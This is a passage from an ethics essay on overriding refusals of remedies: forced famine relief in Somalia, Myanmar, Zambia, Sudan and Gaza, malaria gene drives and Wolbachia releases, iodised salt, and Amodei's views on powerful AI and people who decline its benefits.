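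Sen's two institutions, elections and a free press, are a rough guide to whether a government that refuses aid speaks for its people, since people who can vote out their rulers and read criticism of them have some control over what is refused in their name. But an elected government may starve a minority region that voted against it, and a dictator may share his people's objection. What hungry people do when food is within reach is also evidence. Even where a government plainly does not speak for them, force may fail or kill more people than it feeds, so an intervention also needs a practical justification.

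### Somalia, 1992–1993

Somalia had no government to override after rebels drove out its dictator, Mohamed Siad Barre, in January 1991 and then fought one another. War and drought caused a famine that killed more than 200,000 people by one estimate. The worst-hit area lay between the Juba and Shebelle rivers, where militias had stripped poorly armed farming communities of their grain.

Relief food attracted gunmen because famine had made it valuable. A militia leader could pay his fighters with a truckload of grain or sell it to buy weapons, and unpaid gunmen stole food for their own families. Aid agencies had to hire armed guards, some from the groups that were robbing them, and pay to use ports and roads. American and UN officials said as much as 80% of the food was being stolen, but some relief workers thought the losses were far smaller.

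There were milder ways to reduce looting. The Red Cross ran hundreds of kitchens that fed about a million people, partly because cooked food spoils quickly and is hard to resell. Some American aid officials wanted to sell grain cheaply through Somali merchants, which would lower prices until grain was hardly worth stealing. The UN's envoy, Mohamed Sahnoun, negotiated patiently with clan elders and militia leaders, but he resigned in October 1992 after publicly criticising the UN's slow response. The 500 Pakistani peacekeepers the UN had sent could barely leave Mogadishu airport.

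On 3 December 1992 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 794, which authorised member states to use "all necessary means" to create a secure environment for relief. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to authorise force without a country's consent. An American-led force landed six days later and grew to about 37,000 troops. They opened Mogadishu's port, escorted convoys and occupied the main towns of the famine zone. Most militia leaders kept out of the troops' way, and the force's commanders made no systematic attempt to disarm the militias.

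Some defenders of the operation credited it with saving as many as 250,000 lives. In 1994 the Refugee Policy Group, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that foreign assistance as a whole had saved about 100,000 people, only about 10,000 of them after the troops arrived. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Deaths had begun to fall months before December, as the Red Cross expanded its kitchens and after many of the weakest people had died. The lower estimate seems better founded, since the higher one includes a decline in deaths that began before the troops arrived. Saving 10,000 lives in five months would still be a considerable achievement.

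The mission changed in May 1993, when a UN force took over with orders to disarm the militias and help rebuild the state. On 5 June fighters loyal to Mohamed Farah Aidid, the most powerful leader in Mogadishu, killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers after an inspection of one of his weapons stores. The Council called for the arrest of those responsible. In July American helicopters fired missiles into a house where leaders of Aidid's clan were meeting, killing dozens of people, some of whom had reportedly come to discuss peace. In October a raid to capture Aidid's lieutenants left 18 American soldiers and several hundred Somalis dead. The Americans left by March 1994 and the UN a year later, while the civil war continued.

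In the relief operation, troops used force against people who were taking food from others, and few Somalis objected. Disarmament meant deciding which armed groups would have power in Somalia, and Aidid had real supporters. A critic of humanitarian force could say that protecting relief always leads to disarmament, because militias will return to looting once the troops leave. This is a serious objection, but the American-led force did limit itself to protecting relief for five months. The losses in Somalia also made later intervention less likely. When the genocide in Rwanda began in April 1994, the United States at first resisted sending a stronger UN force.

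### Myanmar after Cyclone Nargis, 2008

Cyclone Nargis struck the Irrawaddy delta in Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The ruling generals accepted some supplies but delayed visas for foreign aid workers and kept most of them out of the delta. On 10 May they went ahead with a referendum in most of the country on a constitution that protected the army's power. American, British and French naval ships waited offshore with food, water and helicopters.

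France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the Security Council authorise delivery without the generals' consent. He appealed to the responsibility to protect, a doctrine that an international commission set out in 2001. Under this doctrine, a state must protect its people, and if it cannot or will not, the responsibility passes to other states. The commission listed natural disasters among the situations that might justify intervention. But when UN members endorsed the doctrine in 2005, they limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also allowed force only through the Security Council, and only after peaceful means had proved inadequate and the national authorities were "manifestly failing" to protect their people.

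China and Russia opposed even discussing Myanmar in the Council. British officials initially doubted that the doctrine covered natural disasters. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, replied that it could apply if the generals' obstruction was bad enough to be a crime against humanity. He also warned that stretching the doctrine to cover every disaster would turn governments against it and make it harder to use against mass killing.

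The practical objections were just as serious. Helicopters could have dropped rice over the delta, but without people there to distribute it, the strongest survivors would have taken most of it. Sick and injured people also needed clean water and medical care. Agencies such as the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) were already working in Myanmar with local staff, and the generals could have responded to an unauthorised landing by expelling or arresting them.

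On 19 May the foreign ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Myanmar belongs, agreed to lead an international relief effort. Four days later the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, met Myanmar's ruler, Than Shwe, who agreed to admit aid workers of all nationalities. ASEAN, the UN and the government then set up a joint group in Yangon to settle disputes over visas and access. The generals were evidently more willing to accept foreigners supervised by neighbouring countries than by Western navies, much as Kano had accepted polio vaccine from Indonesia.

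Observers had feared a second wave of deaths from hunger and disease, but surveys found no sign of a large one. Burmese volunteers helped prevent it by driving supplies into the delta without waiting for permission. Earlier help would probably have saved some of the people who died during the three weeks of obstruction, but nobody has a reliable count of them. The threat of force may have made ASEAN's offer more attractive to Than Shwe, so the outcome does not show that negotiation alone would have worked.

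The generals had ignored the result of the last national election, in 1990, and had little claim to speak for survivors in the delta. The case for overriding them was strong in principle, but an invasion would have been a poor way to deliver food.

In Syria, the UN delivered relief without the government's consent and without an invasion. In July 2014, under Resolution 2165, the Security Council authorised UN convoys to enter rebel-held areas from neighbouring countries. The UN had only to notify the Syrian government. The convoys helped millions of people over the following years. This was possible because the neighbouring countries cooperated and rebels controlled the Syrian side of the main crossings, so the trucks could enter without fighting the Syrian army. Russia and China used their votes to reduce the number of crossings, and in 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal of the last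 one.

### Zambia's refusal of genetically modified maize, 2002

In 2002, drought, floods and bad policy left about 14 million people in six southern African countries short of food, including two to three million in Zambia. The United States offered maize through WFP. Roughly a third of the American crop was genetically modified, and exporters did not keep it separate from the rest. Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, refused the maize, saying that hunger was no reason to feed his people "poison".

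His government gave two main reasons for the ban. The first was that modified maize might be unsafe for Zambians, many of whom eat maize at nearly every meal, even though Americans ate it less often without apparent harm. The second was that farmers might plant some of the grain, which could spread its genes to local varieties and endanger exports to Europe, where consumers distrusted such crops. UN agencies replied that the maize was unlikely to harm anyone who ate it. Zambian scientists toured laboratories in Africa, Europe and the United States, then advised the government to keep the ban as a precaution.

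As a compromise, neighbouring Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted the maize on condition that it was milled first, so that nobody could plant it. Zambia refused even the milled maize. This weakened its position, because milling removed the danger to other people's crops and left only the danger to those who ate the food, so the refusal resembled paternalism. The government could have labelled the flour and let each family decide, although a parent with starving children is poorly placed to weigh an unfamiliar risk.

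It is uncertain whether Mwanawasa spoke for hungry Zambians. He had won the presidency in December 2001 with only 29% of the vote, in an election his opponents challenged. But Zambia had opposition parties and critical newspapers, the government held a public consultation, and many farmers' groups and churches supported the ban. Some of the hungriest people disagreed with it. In one southern district, villagers broke into a storehouse and took the banned maize.

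No outside power tried to deliver the maize against the government's wishes. American officials harshly criticised the decision, but WFP removed thousands of tonnes already in the country and looked for unmodified grain elsewhere. The change delayed deliveries and reduced some rations. Investigators did not record mass starvation, and the harvest of 2003 was good. But nobody measured mortality carefully enough to rule out a smaller number of deaths, so the evidence doesn't support claims that the ban killed thousands or that it killed nobody.

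Donors could buy food that Zambia would accept, a milder option than forcing the maize in, but they did so late and only in part. Buying grain in the region costs money that a donor with surplus maize would rather not spend, and it can raise prices for other poor buyers. But these are ordinary drawbacks of relief, and they fall far short of justifying overriding a government with some claim to represent its people.

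### Sudan and Gaza, 2025–2026

War between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, began in April 2023. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the UN-backed body that monitors hunger, has since confirmed famine in several places. They include El Fasher, a city in Darfur that the RSF besieged and then captured in October 2025, and Kadugli in South Kordofan, according to allAfrica's *Child Malnutrition Hits Catastrophic Levels in Parts of Sudan* (2026). Anews' *Sudan famine risk persists as 19.5M face acute hunger* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the IPC identified no area in famine, but 135,000 people faced catastrophic hunger and 19.5 million faced acute food insecurity.

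By October conditions were worsening again. Drought covered more than half the country, and in two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, 38% and 30.8% of children were acutely malnourished. allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* reports that two trucks doing work for WFP came under fire on 2 and 3 October, and at least one person was killed. According to allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster*, the Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese civilian coalition, also blames visa restrictions, looting and harassment of the neighbourhood groups that run local relief. The coalition politically opposes the warring parties, but the UN-backed monitors describe much the same obstacles.

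Outside powers have neither sent troops to open the roads nor fully funded the relief that could get through. The UN's 2026 plan for Sudan asked for about $2.9 billion to help 20.4 million people, or roughly $140 each. Donors had provided 5.5% by early February, 20% by April and still less than half by 8 October. The United States had supplied nearly 44% of Sudan's aid in 2024. When its aid agency stopped funding neighbourhood groups, about 80% of the community kitchens those groups supported had to close, according to Zeteo's *Famine Conditions Spread in Sudan Amid World’s Worst Hunger Crisis*.

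This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that people who can end a great harm will force their solution on anyone who stands in the way. In Sudan, governments with ample food and money have often stopped at a step that needed no force. Soldiers sent to protect convoys across Darfur might also have to fight two armies with foreign backers, over an area about the size of France.

Israel imposed an almost total blockade on humanitarian aid to Gaza from early March to mid-May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile* (2026). Israeli officials said the blockade would pressure Hamas into releasing hostages and that Hamas was stealing aid. In April, WFP said it had more than 116,000 tonnes of food ready to enter, enough to feed a million people for up to four months. In August, the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate. About 514,000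 people, nearly a quarter of the Gaza Strip's population, were then in famine conditions, according to Reporter.gr's *Ενδείξεις υποχώρησης του λιμού στη Γάζα*, which draws on Reuters.

The IPC classifies an area as in famine when at least 20% of its people face an extreme lack of food, about one child in three is acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or from malnutrition combined with disease. Israel denied that there was a famine in Gaza and has called the IPC's assessments biased and based on incomplete data. Its foreign ministry says Israel has let in more than 1.8 million tonnes of food since the ceasefire of October 2025. The IPC found a marked improvement after the ceasefire, but 1.2 million people, or 59% of Gaza's population, were in a food crisis or worse between April and June 2026 (Daily Sabah's *Gaza hunger crisis eases, but aid cuts threaten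 renewed surge*).

Palestinians in Gaza had no vote over the Israeli officials who controlled the crossings, and few can have wanted the crossings closed to food. Forcing them open would have freed people rather than overridden them, but no one did so. Several governments instead dropped food from aircraft with Israel's permission, which delivered far less than trucks could. The United States, Israel's main ally, vetoed Security Council resolutions in June and September 2025 that demanded a ceasefire and an end to restrictions on aid. Access improved through diplomatic pressure and a ceasefire agreement.

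### Abuse, error and selective use

A government that wants to invade its neighbour can claim to be rescuing people. Russia cited a responsibility to protect when it sent troops into Georgia in August 2008, three months after Nargis. Even an authorised intervention can exceed its purpose. In 2011 the Security Council permitted force to protect civilians in Libya, and the NATO-led air campaign went on to help rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had abstained, later pointed to Libya when they blocked resolutions on Syria. The way governments used their authority in Libya may therefore have harmed hungry people in Syria.

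Requiring the Council's approval makes abuse harder, and limiting an operation to ports, roads and convoys makes it easier to see when troops have gone beyond relief. Neither removes the danger, because the officials who decide whether the limits still apply are often the ones who want to go further.

Errors are also likely, because officials must decide before they know how bad a famine will be. Several years after the famine in Malawi, researchers' estimates of the death toll differed by a factor of about a hundred. A foreign minister with a week to act will know less than those researchers did. In Somalia, the main reason for sending troops was the theft of food, but officials disagreed about how much was being stolen. Waiting for certainty is also dangerous, because a malnourished child may die before anyone completes a survey. These risks favour steps that officials can reverse if they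 turn out to be wrong, such as sending convoys across a border without consent, over steps like removing a government.

Critics complain, with good evidence, that powerful states intervene selectively. The Council could agree on Somalia because no government there could object and no permanent member was protecting one of the militias. Myanmar had China's support, Syria had Russia's and Israel had America's. A defender of intervention can fairly answer that failing to help people in Darfur does not make it wrong to have helped people in Baidoa, one of the worst-hit Somali towns. But selectivity makes it harder to call the doctrine a responsibility, because its strongest supporters treat it as optional. It also gives weak governments a reason to suspect the motives of any country that offers to protect their people, and so to keep out relief workers they would otherwise have welcomed.

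## Gene drives against malaria: a remedy that individuals cannot refuse

Some scientists hope to fight malaria by releasing mosquitoes that carry a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population by itself. People in the area wouldn't have to take medicine or let in a health worker, but they also couldn't decline the change. It might even reach countries that had never agreed to it, since a government can't turn mosquitoes back at its border as it can trucks carrying food aid.

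Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, up from 598,000 in 2023, according to The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026). About 95% of them died in the WHO's African Region, where three-quarters of the dead were children under five. The older tools are also becoming less effective. Of 53 countries that reported on the insecticides most common in bed nets, 48 had confirmed resistant mosquitoes.

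### How a gene drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes one of the two at random to each of its offspring. About half the offspring inherit an ordinary genetic change carried on one copy, but nearly all inherit a gene drive. The usual drive contains instructions for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a guide molecule that directs Cas9 to a particular place. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, Cas9 cuts the chromosome that lacks the drive. The cell repairs the cut using the other chromosome as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome.

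Suppose that 1% of the mosquitoes in an area carry a perfect drive, that they mate at random, and that carriers are as fertile as the rest. A young mosquito escapes the drive only if neither of its parents carries it. In the first generation the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, so 2% of the young are carriers. Squaring the share of non-carriers again gives the next generation, and so on:

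| Generation | Carriers of an ordinary gene | Carriers of a perfect drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | about 1% | 3.9% |
| 4 | about 1% | 14.9% |
| 6 | about 1% | 47.4% |
| 8 | about 1% | 92.4% |
| 10 | about 1% | over 99.9% |

In a warm climate, ten generations take about a year. Real drives spread more slowly, mainly because carriers tend to have fewer offspring.

Researchers are developing two kinds of gene drive. Population suppression reduces the number of mosquitoes, usually by making females sterile. Population modification leaves the mosquitoes alive but stops the malaria parasite from developing inside them.

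The best-known suppression drive disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need in order to develop normally. Females with two disrupted copies can't bite or lay eggs, but males remain fertile, and so do most females with one copy. The drive spreads while it is rare because hardly any female has two copies, but once it is common, most females are sterile. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) reports that males with one copy passed the drive to 95.9% of their offspring and females to 99.4%, but that these females had only half the normal number of larvae. At those rates, carriers would increase by about 45% a generation while they were rare, instead of doubling. The team put 150 male carriers and 450 ordinary mosquitoes in each of two cages. One population stopped laying eggs in generation 8 and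 the other in generation 12.

Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, repeated the test in indoor cages about 300 times as large, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together and could swarm and search for food. All four populations that received the drive died out within 245 to 311 days, while two without it survived. The researchers found no mutation that blocked the drive and left the gene working. Such mutations had caused an earlier drive against a different fertility gene to fail. But a wild population is far larger than a caged one, so a rare mutation has many more chances to arise, and Kyrou and colleagues do not claim that their drive is resistance-proof.

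The newest results are mostly about modification. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (Habtewold, Lwetoijera and colleagues, 2025) describes a strain made in Tanzania that produces two antimicrobial substances, one originally from a frog and one from the honeybee. The strain strongly inhibited parasites taken from infected local children, whereas earlier studies had used parasites that laboratories had kept for decades. It can't spread by itself. When the researchers crossed it with a second strain that supplied Cas9, 94.2% of the offspring inherited the change, compared with 48.3% without Cas9. Because the two parts are separate, scientists could ask people's permission to test only the antimalarial part outdoors, before anyone has to decide about a self-spreading version.

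In *Compound effector genes suppress malaria parasite infections in gene-drive population modification strains*, Carballar-Lejarazú, Dong and colleagues (2026) built complete drives that each carry several antimalarial genes. Between 95% and 100% of offspring inherited the drives, and the mosquitoes had significantly fewer parasites. In *Anopheles gambiae*, however, the team could not maintain colonies with two copies of the drive beyond four generations. A drive that weakens its carriers this much may spread poorly in the wild.

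### Is it coercion if nobody makes a threat?

Individuals cannot opt out of a gene drive, a technology Amodei mentions in writing about what powerful AI could do for health. Unlike a vaccination campaign, a gene drive needs nothing from residents once the mosquitoes are released, so premise 3, that the solution fails without the refusers, is false here as a matter of biology. Objectors can still block a release politically, but only before it happens.

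Releasing the mosquitoes is not coercion by Nozick's definition, because whoever releases them makes no threat and isn't trying to keep anyone from choosing some act. It isn't physical coercion either, because nobody holds a resident down. Bales's "power over" doesn't fit well, since the residents have to live with different mosquitoes but don't have to do anything they would not otherwise do.

Releasing a gene drive could be wrong even if it coerces nobody. A man who repaints his neighbour's house while she is away has not coerced her, but he has taken a decision that was hers, even if the new colour is an improvement. A defender of gene drives can answer that wild mosquitoes belong to nobody, and that governments have long drained marshes and sprayed insecticide without asking each resident. This is a good answer for a change that stays in one district and that officials can stop, but it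 is less convincing for a drive that may spread across a continent and stay there.

Coercion could still occur around a release. Police might clear protesters from the site, or a donor might threaten to cut a reluctant country's aid. But a government would need far less force than the smallpox teams used in Bihar, and that would make residents' consent easier to ignore. People who can spoil a campaign by locking their doors have some bargaining power, and health workers have to listen to them. The women who formed a human shield around their sacred pond in Nigeria got an explanation from a general they respected. Residents would have no such bargaining power after the release of a gene drive, so officials who dislike persuading people could skip it.

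### Who has to agree before a release

International law is loose on whether people must consent to a gene-drive release. At a 2018 conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined, campaigners proposed a moratorium on releasing gene-drive organisms. More than a hundred scientists signed an open letter against it, and governments rejected the proposal. They agreed instead that any release should follow a case-by-case assessment of the risks. Where appropriate, governments should also have "sought or obtained" the consent or approval of the indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Because of the word "or", a government could claim to have met this condition by asking a village for its consent, even if the village refused.

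Target Malaria, a research consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, works in stages, beginning with genetically modified mosquitoes that have no gene drive. Its partners in Burkina Faso carried out Africa's first release of genetically modified mosquitoes on 1 July 2019, as they recount in Springer Nature Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. They released sterile males, which could not pass on the modification. The project has tried to get agreement at several levels. It asked householders individually before working in their homes, but sought the village's collective consent for the release.

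For a second release in 2025, the team obtained approval from the national biosafety agency, the environmental assessment agency and a health research ethics committee. Target Malaria (2025) also reports that the communities at its field sites agreed, but it wants to go ahead, so it is not a neutral judge of whether people understood the plan or felt free to reject it. People who have accepted two harmless stages of a programme may also find it harder to stop it at the third.

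Agreement in a few villages gives Africans little influence over the rules. Hartley, Smith and colleagues observed that international bodies were drafting guidelines on the risks of gene drives with few African stakeholders involved, even though scientists expected the first field trials to take place in Africa.

### Burkina Faso stops the project

On 11 August 2025, researchers with the Target Malaria project released about 16,000 male mosquitoes, modified to father almost only sons, in the village of Souroukoudingan in Burkina Faso. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so the change would have faded from the wild population. A week later, police raided the project's partner institute in Bobo-Dioulasso and sealed its laboratories. Officers searched everyone in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets, according to the minutes of a later meeting reported in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina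 Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). On 22 August, the government announced it had ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. The scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and officials sent a team to spray insecticide in the village.

The government gave biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty as its reasons, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026). A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had already criticised the release. Its representative, Ali Tapsoba, wants a moratorium because he thinks reducing mosquito numbers could affect the environment unpredictably.

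So it was the government that used force, to refuse the remedy. It had issued the researchers' permits a month earlier, and they complied when it changed its mind. No foreign government or donor tried to continue without permission. This is weak evidence against the prediction that people with a powerful remedy will impose it, because Target Malaria relied on Burkinabè scientists and had no means of resisting the police, and its mosquitoes were not yet a remedy. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-spreading gene drive, spraying one village a couple of weeks later might not have removed it.

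If the villagers had agreed, as Target Malaria reports, the government's refusal also overrode their collective consent. The army took power in Burkina Faso in 2022 and has not held an election since, so its claim to speak for the villagers is weak by Sen's two tests, elections and a free press. But critics outside the government also objected to the project.

The decision also disrupted the plans of Ugandan scientists who were working on their own modified mosquitoes, according to Nakkazi's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (2025). Uganda has since continued with contained studies of mosquitoes that produce mostly males, again without a drive. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra, Ghana, to discuss how to regulate such work. No one has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes in the wild. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials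 in an African country by 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive* (2026).

Reported malaria deaths in Burkina Faso fell by 44%, from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden*. The country distributed about 15 million bed nets, extended vaccination to every health district and destroyed more than two million mosquito breeding sites with the help of local families. Reported deaths miss many people who die at home, and a single year may be unusual. Still, it is unfair to accuse officials of choosing malaria if they refuse a gene drive while these methods are working. The case for a drive is stronger over the long term, because nets and vaccines need new funding every year. In 2024 the world spent $3.9 billion fighting malaria, less than half of the target for 2025 (TRT World's *New tools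 against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*).

### Wolbachia mosquitoes in Yogyakarta

Several cities have already released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and can spread through a mosquito population by itself. In *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, the bacterium makes it harder for the virus to multiply. Mothers pass *Wolbachia* to their young. When a male with it mates with a female without it, her eggs do not hatch, so females with the bacterium have an advantage and it becomes more common.

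Adi Utarini and colleagues divided the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta into 24 areas and released *Wolbachia* mosquitoes in 12 of them, chosen at random. They then tested people who came to clinics with a fever. Of those from the treated areas, 2.3% had dengue, compared with 9.4% of those from the other areas. They estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the releases had reduced dengue by 77%. This is much stronger evidence than exists for any gene drive, because the trial measured illness in people rather than what happened to caged mosquitoes.

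Before the trial, the organisers ran a long public campaign and obtained written approval from community leaders across the city. Families could refuse to keep a container of mosquito eggs in their yard, but they would still have to live among the mosquitoes. The leaders' approval has the same weakness as in the smallpox campaign, because nobody knows how many residents would have voted against the trial.

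*Wolbachia* is easier to contain than the gene drives now in development. It tends to die out unless a fairly large share of the local mosquitoes carry it, so a few strays seldom establish it in the next town. One city can therefore accept it without deciding for its neighbours. Refusal can also work. In late 2023, officials in Bali postponed a planned release after residents objected.

### Iodised salt and the duty on producers

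Salt iodisation changes what a whole population eats. Too little iodine during pregnancy can damage a child's brain, and adding iodine to salt prevents this for a few cents per person a year. More than 120 countries require it. Producers face penalties if they sell salt without iodine for people to eat. Shoppers face no penalty and usually don't notice the change. The law coerces producers, but it removes an option for shoppers without threatening them. Their position is a little like that of villagers after a mosquito release.

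India banned the sale of non-iodised salt for eating in 1998, then lifted the ban in 2000, arguing that the government should leave such matters to informed choice. Household surveys suggest that the share of homes with adequately iodised salt fell from about half to less than a third within a few years. The government later restored the ban. The surveys are not perfectly comparable, but such a large fall is some evidence that producers would not have iodised enough salt voluntarily. Switzerland, however, has reached most households without compulsion by selling both kinds of salt and promoting the iodised one. This is easier in a rich country with a few large salt producers than in India, which has thousands of small ones.

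India's reversal also shows how a salt law differs from a gene drive. Parliament or a ministry can repeal the law, and the salt in the shops changes within months. The repeal does not affect the salt in Nepal unless Nepal imports its salt from India.

### Should one village or one state have a veto?

One argument for a veto is that individuals can't refuse. If a mother can't keep the new mosquitoes away from her children, her community's right to say no is her only protection. A mistaken release may also be hard to reverse, whereas a community that wrongly refuses can change its mind the next year. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* describes mosquitoes that stopped a drive from spreading in cages. But using them would mean releasing another genetically modified insect among people who had not wanted the first, and it would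 not bring back mosquitoes that had already disappeared.

The main argument against waiting is that people who die in the meantime can't benefit from a later change of mind. Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos* criticizes some campaigners for describing the risks of gene drives vividly while leaving out the risks of doing nothing. About 579,000 people died of malaria in the African Region in 2024. If a drive prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 58,000 more deaths. This estimate assumes that the drive works outdoors, which no field trial has yet shown, so it is a much stronger reason to test gene drives than to release them across a continent.

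Requiring everyone to agree would also stop almost anything. If 20 villages decide independently and each has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 36%. With 100 villages, it is below 1%. A veto would then mostly affect people who had wanted the release.

Villages can't each decide for themselves about a drive designed to spread from a small number of mosquitoes. A village that accepts the mosquitoes is also deciding for its neighbours, and one that refuses will probably get them anyway unless its veto covers its neighbours' land too. Supporters of gene drives tend to notice that it is unfair for one village to block the rest, and opponents that it is unfair for one village to expose the rest, but both problems arise because the drive spreads. A village veto therefore makes sense for a small trial with mosquitoes that can't spread, where most of the burden is local, but much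 less sense for a full release.

That leaves states to give or refuse consent. In The Star's *Create legal path for gene drive mosquitoes, experts say* (2025), Charles Mugoya, who works on regulation for Target Malaria, says that gene-drive mosquitoes would not stay in one region and that "all the countries have to build consensus". A government is better placed than a village to assess the science, and it can negotiate with its neighbours. But if any one state can block the others, it can also demand a lot in return for agreeing. The smallpox campaign faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccinating, which weakened their neighbours' efforts. Cohen reports that dedicated funding from 1967, even in small amounts, was critical to persuading governments to expand their programmes. An offer of new money, unlike a threat to cut routine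 aid, respects a state's right to refuse.

A less powerful drive might avoid some of these disputes. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis et al., 2025) describes males that pass on a gene for female sterility to far more than half their offspring. Daughters that inherit the gene are sterile, so only males can pass it on, and it dies out unless people keep releasing more of them. Repeated releases eliminated mosquitoes in cages. A country that adopted this method could stop it by closing the insectary, and its neighbours would be less exposed. Under the rule of the least restrictive alternative, regulators should prefer it to a self-spreading drive if it would save about as many lives. Doing so would probably cost more, since someone would have to keep breeding mosquitoes and carrying them to remote villages. Governments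 may then have to decide how many additional malaria deaths they would accept to be able to stop the drive.

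## Powerful AI as the problem-solver: proposals and objections

Each remedy so far dealt with one disease or one kind of shortage. An AI system that could do the work of thousands of scientists might produce many cures within a few years, and people could object to any of them. Amodei described that prospect in detail, and optimistically, in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He says such a system could defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty in five to ten years.

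### Human constraints on intelligence

Amodei thinks more intelligence does not help when something else is limiting progress. Even a brilliant system has to wait for experiments to finish and cannot break physical laws. He also describes "constraints from humans". People distrust treatments, governments keep bad policies, and the law requires slow clinical trials. He writes that an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the aims people intended it to have, would not want to break laws or harm people to get past these obstacles.

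This contradicts premise 5, that the holder of the capacity will use force, for any AI that works as intended. But it does so partly by definition, since Amodei could say that any system that forced a cure on people was not aligned. His claim is better read as a requirement for the builders of such systems than as evidence of how the systems will behave.

He also expects powerful AI to gradually find ethical ways around human constraints. For example, it could improve clinical trials or help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes that regulators prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, since a drug now typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process. Changes like these could speed up cures without taking away patients' right to refuse them.

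He also mentions eradicating some diseases by releasing mosquitoes that carry a protective bacterium or a gene drive, because this needs only "one or a few centralized actions", but this does take that right away. A campaign that treats millions of people individually is harder to run, largely because someone has to get their agreement. A mosquito release coerces nobody in the strict sense, but residents cannot opt out of it. A developer could therefore keep a promise never to coerce anyone and still leave people without a choice.

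### The opt-out problem

Some people will decline AI's benefits even when they could easily have them. Amodei compares them to the anti-vaccine movement and worries that the people least able to make good decisions could turn down technologies that would improve their decisions, fall further and further behind, and form an underclass. But he writes, "I don't think it is ethically okay to coerce people", and proposes improving their understanding of science instead, perhaps with AI's help.

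Amodei expects the problem to fade because people often rail against new technology and then adopt it, at least when each can decide individually. Technologies such as nuclear power stalled mostly because of collective political decisions. The history of remedies partly fits this, since governments in Kano, Zambia and Burkina Faso stopped programmes that at least some residents wanted. But adoption by most people is enough only when a remedy protects whoever takes it. Measles still spreads in the United States, although most children have had the vaccine. Amodei does not say what a government should do if a minority still refuses a remedy of that kind after every explanation. Taken literally, his statement would rule out even school vaccine requirements, which Mill's harm principle can allow.

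Someone could also use the vicious circle to argue for force. If refusing a technology leaves a woman less able to reconsider, briefly forcing her to use it might restore her ability to choose, as when doctors treat a delirious patient who resists. But somebody has to decide whose judgment is impaired. India's first census commissioner thought most of the population could not be left to manage their own contraception, and that belief helped to justify sterilising them. A company that sells a decision-making aid has an interest in seeing people who refuse it as bad decision-makers.

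### Economic advice and self-determination

Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can cure diseases, because economies depend more on what people and governments will accept. He imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" matching or beating the roughly 10% annual growth that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. He asks how to get governments to adopt such advice while respecting self-determination, but does not answer.

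Refusing AI's economic advice could be expensive. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from AI-enabled economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Over ten years, 20% annual growth multiplies the size of an economy by 6.2, while 10% multiplies it by 2.6. In that scenario, a government that accepted the technology but declined the advice would leave its country less than half as rich as it could have been.

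A government that refuses the advice imposes that cost on its citizens, unlike a patient who refuses a drug for himself. Yet the case for overriding this government is much weaker than the case for overriding one that blocks food in a famine. The advice may be wrong, and an outside system has no standing to make economic policy's choices between growth and other goals, such as leisure or the survival of small farms. There are also many milder options. A country could try the advice in one province, and opposition parties could ask the AI the same questions and challenge ministers with the answers. A lender might still lose patience and make acceptance a condition of renewing a loan, much as the United States tied grain for India to population control in the 1960s.

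### A coalition with a stick and a carrot

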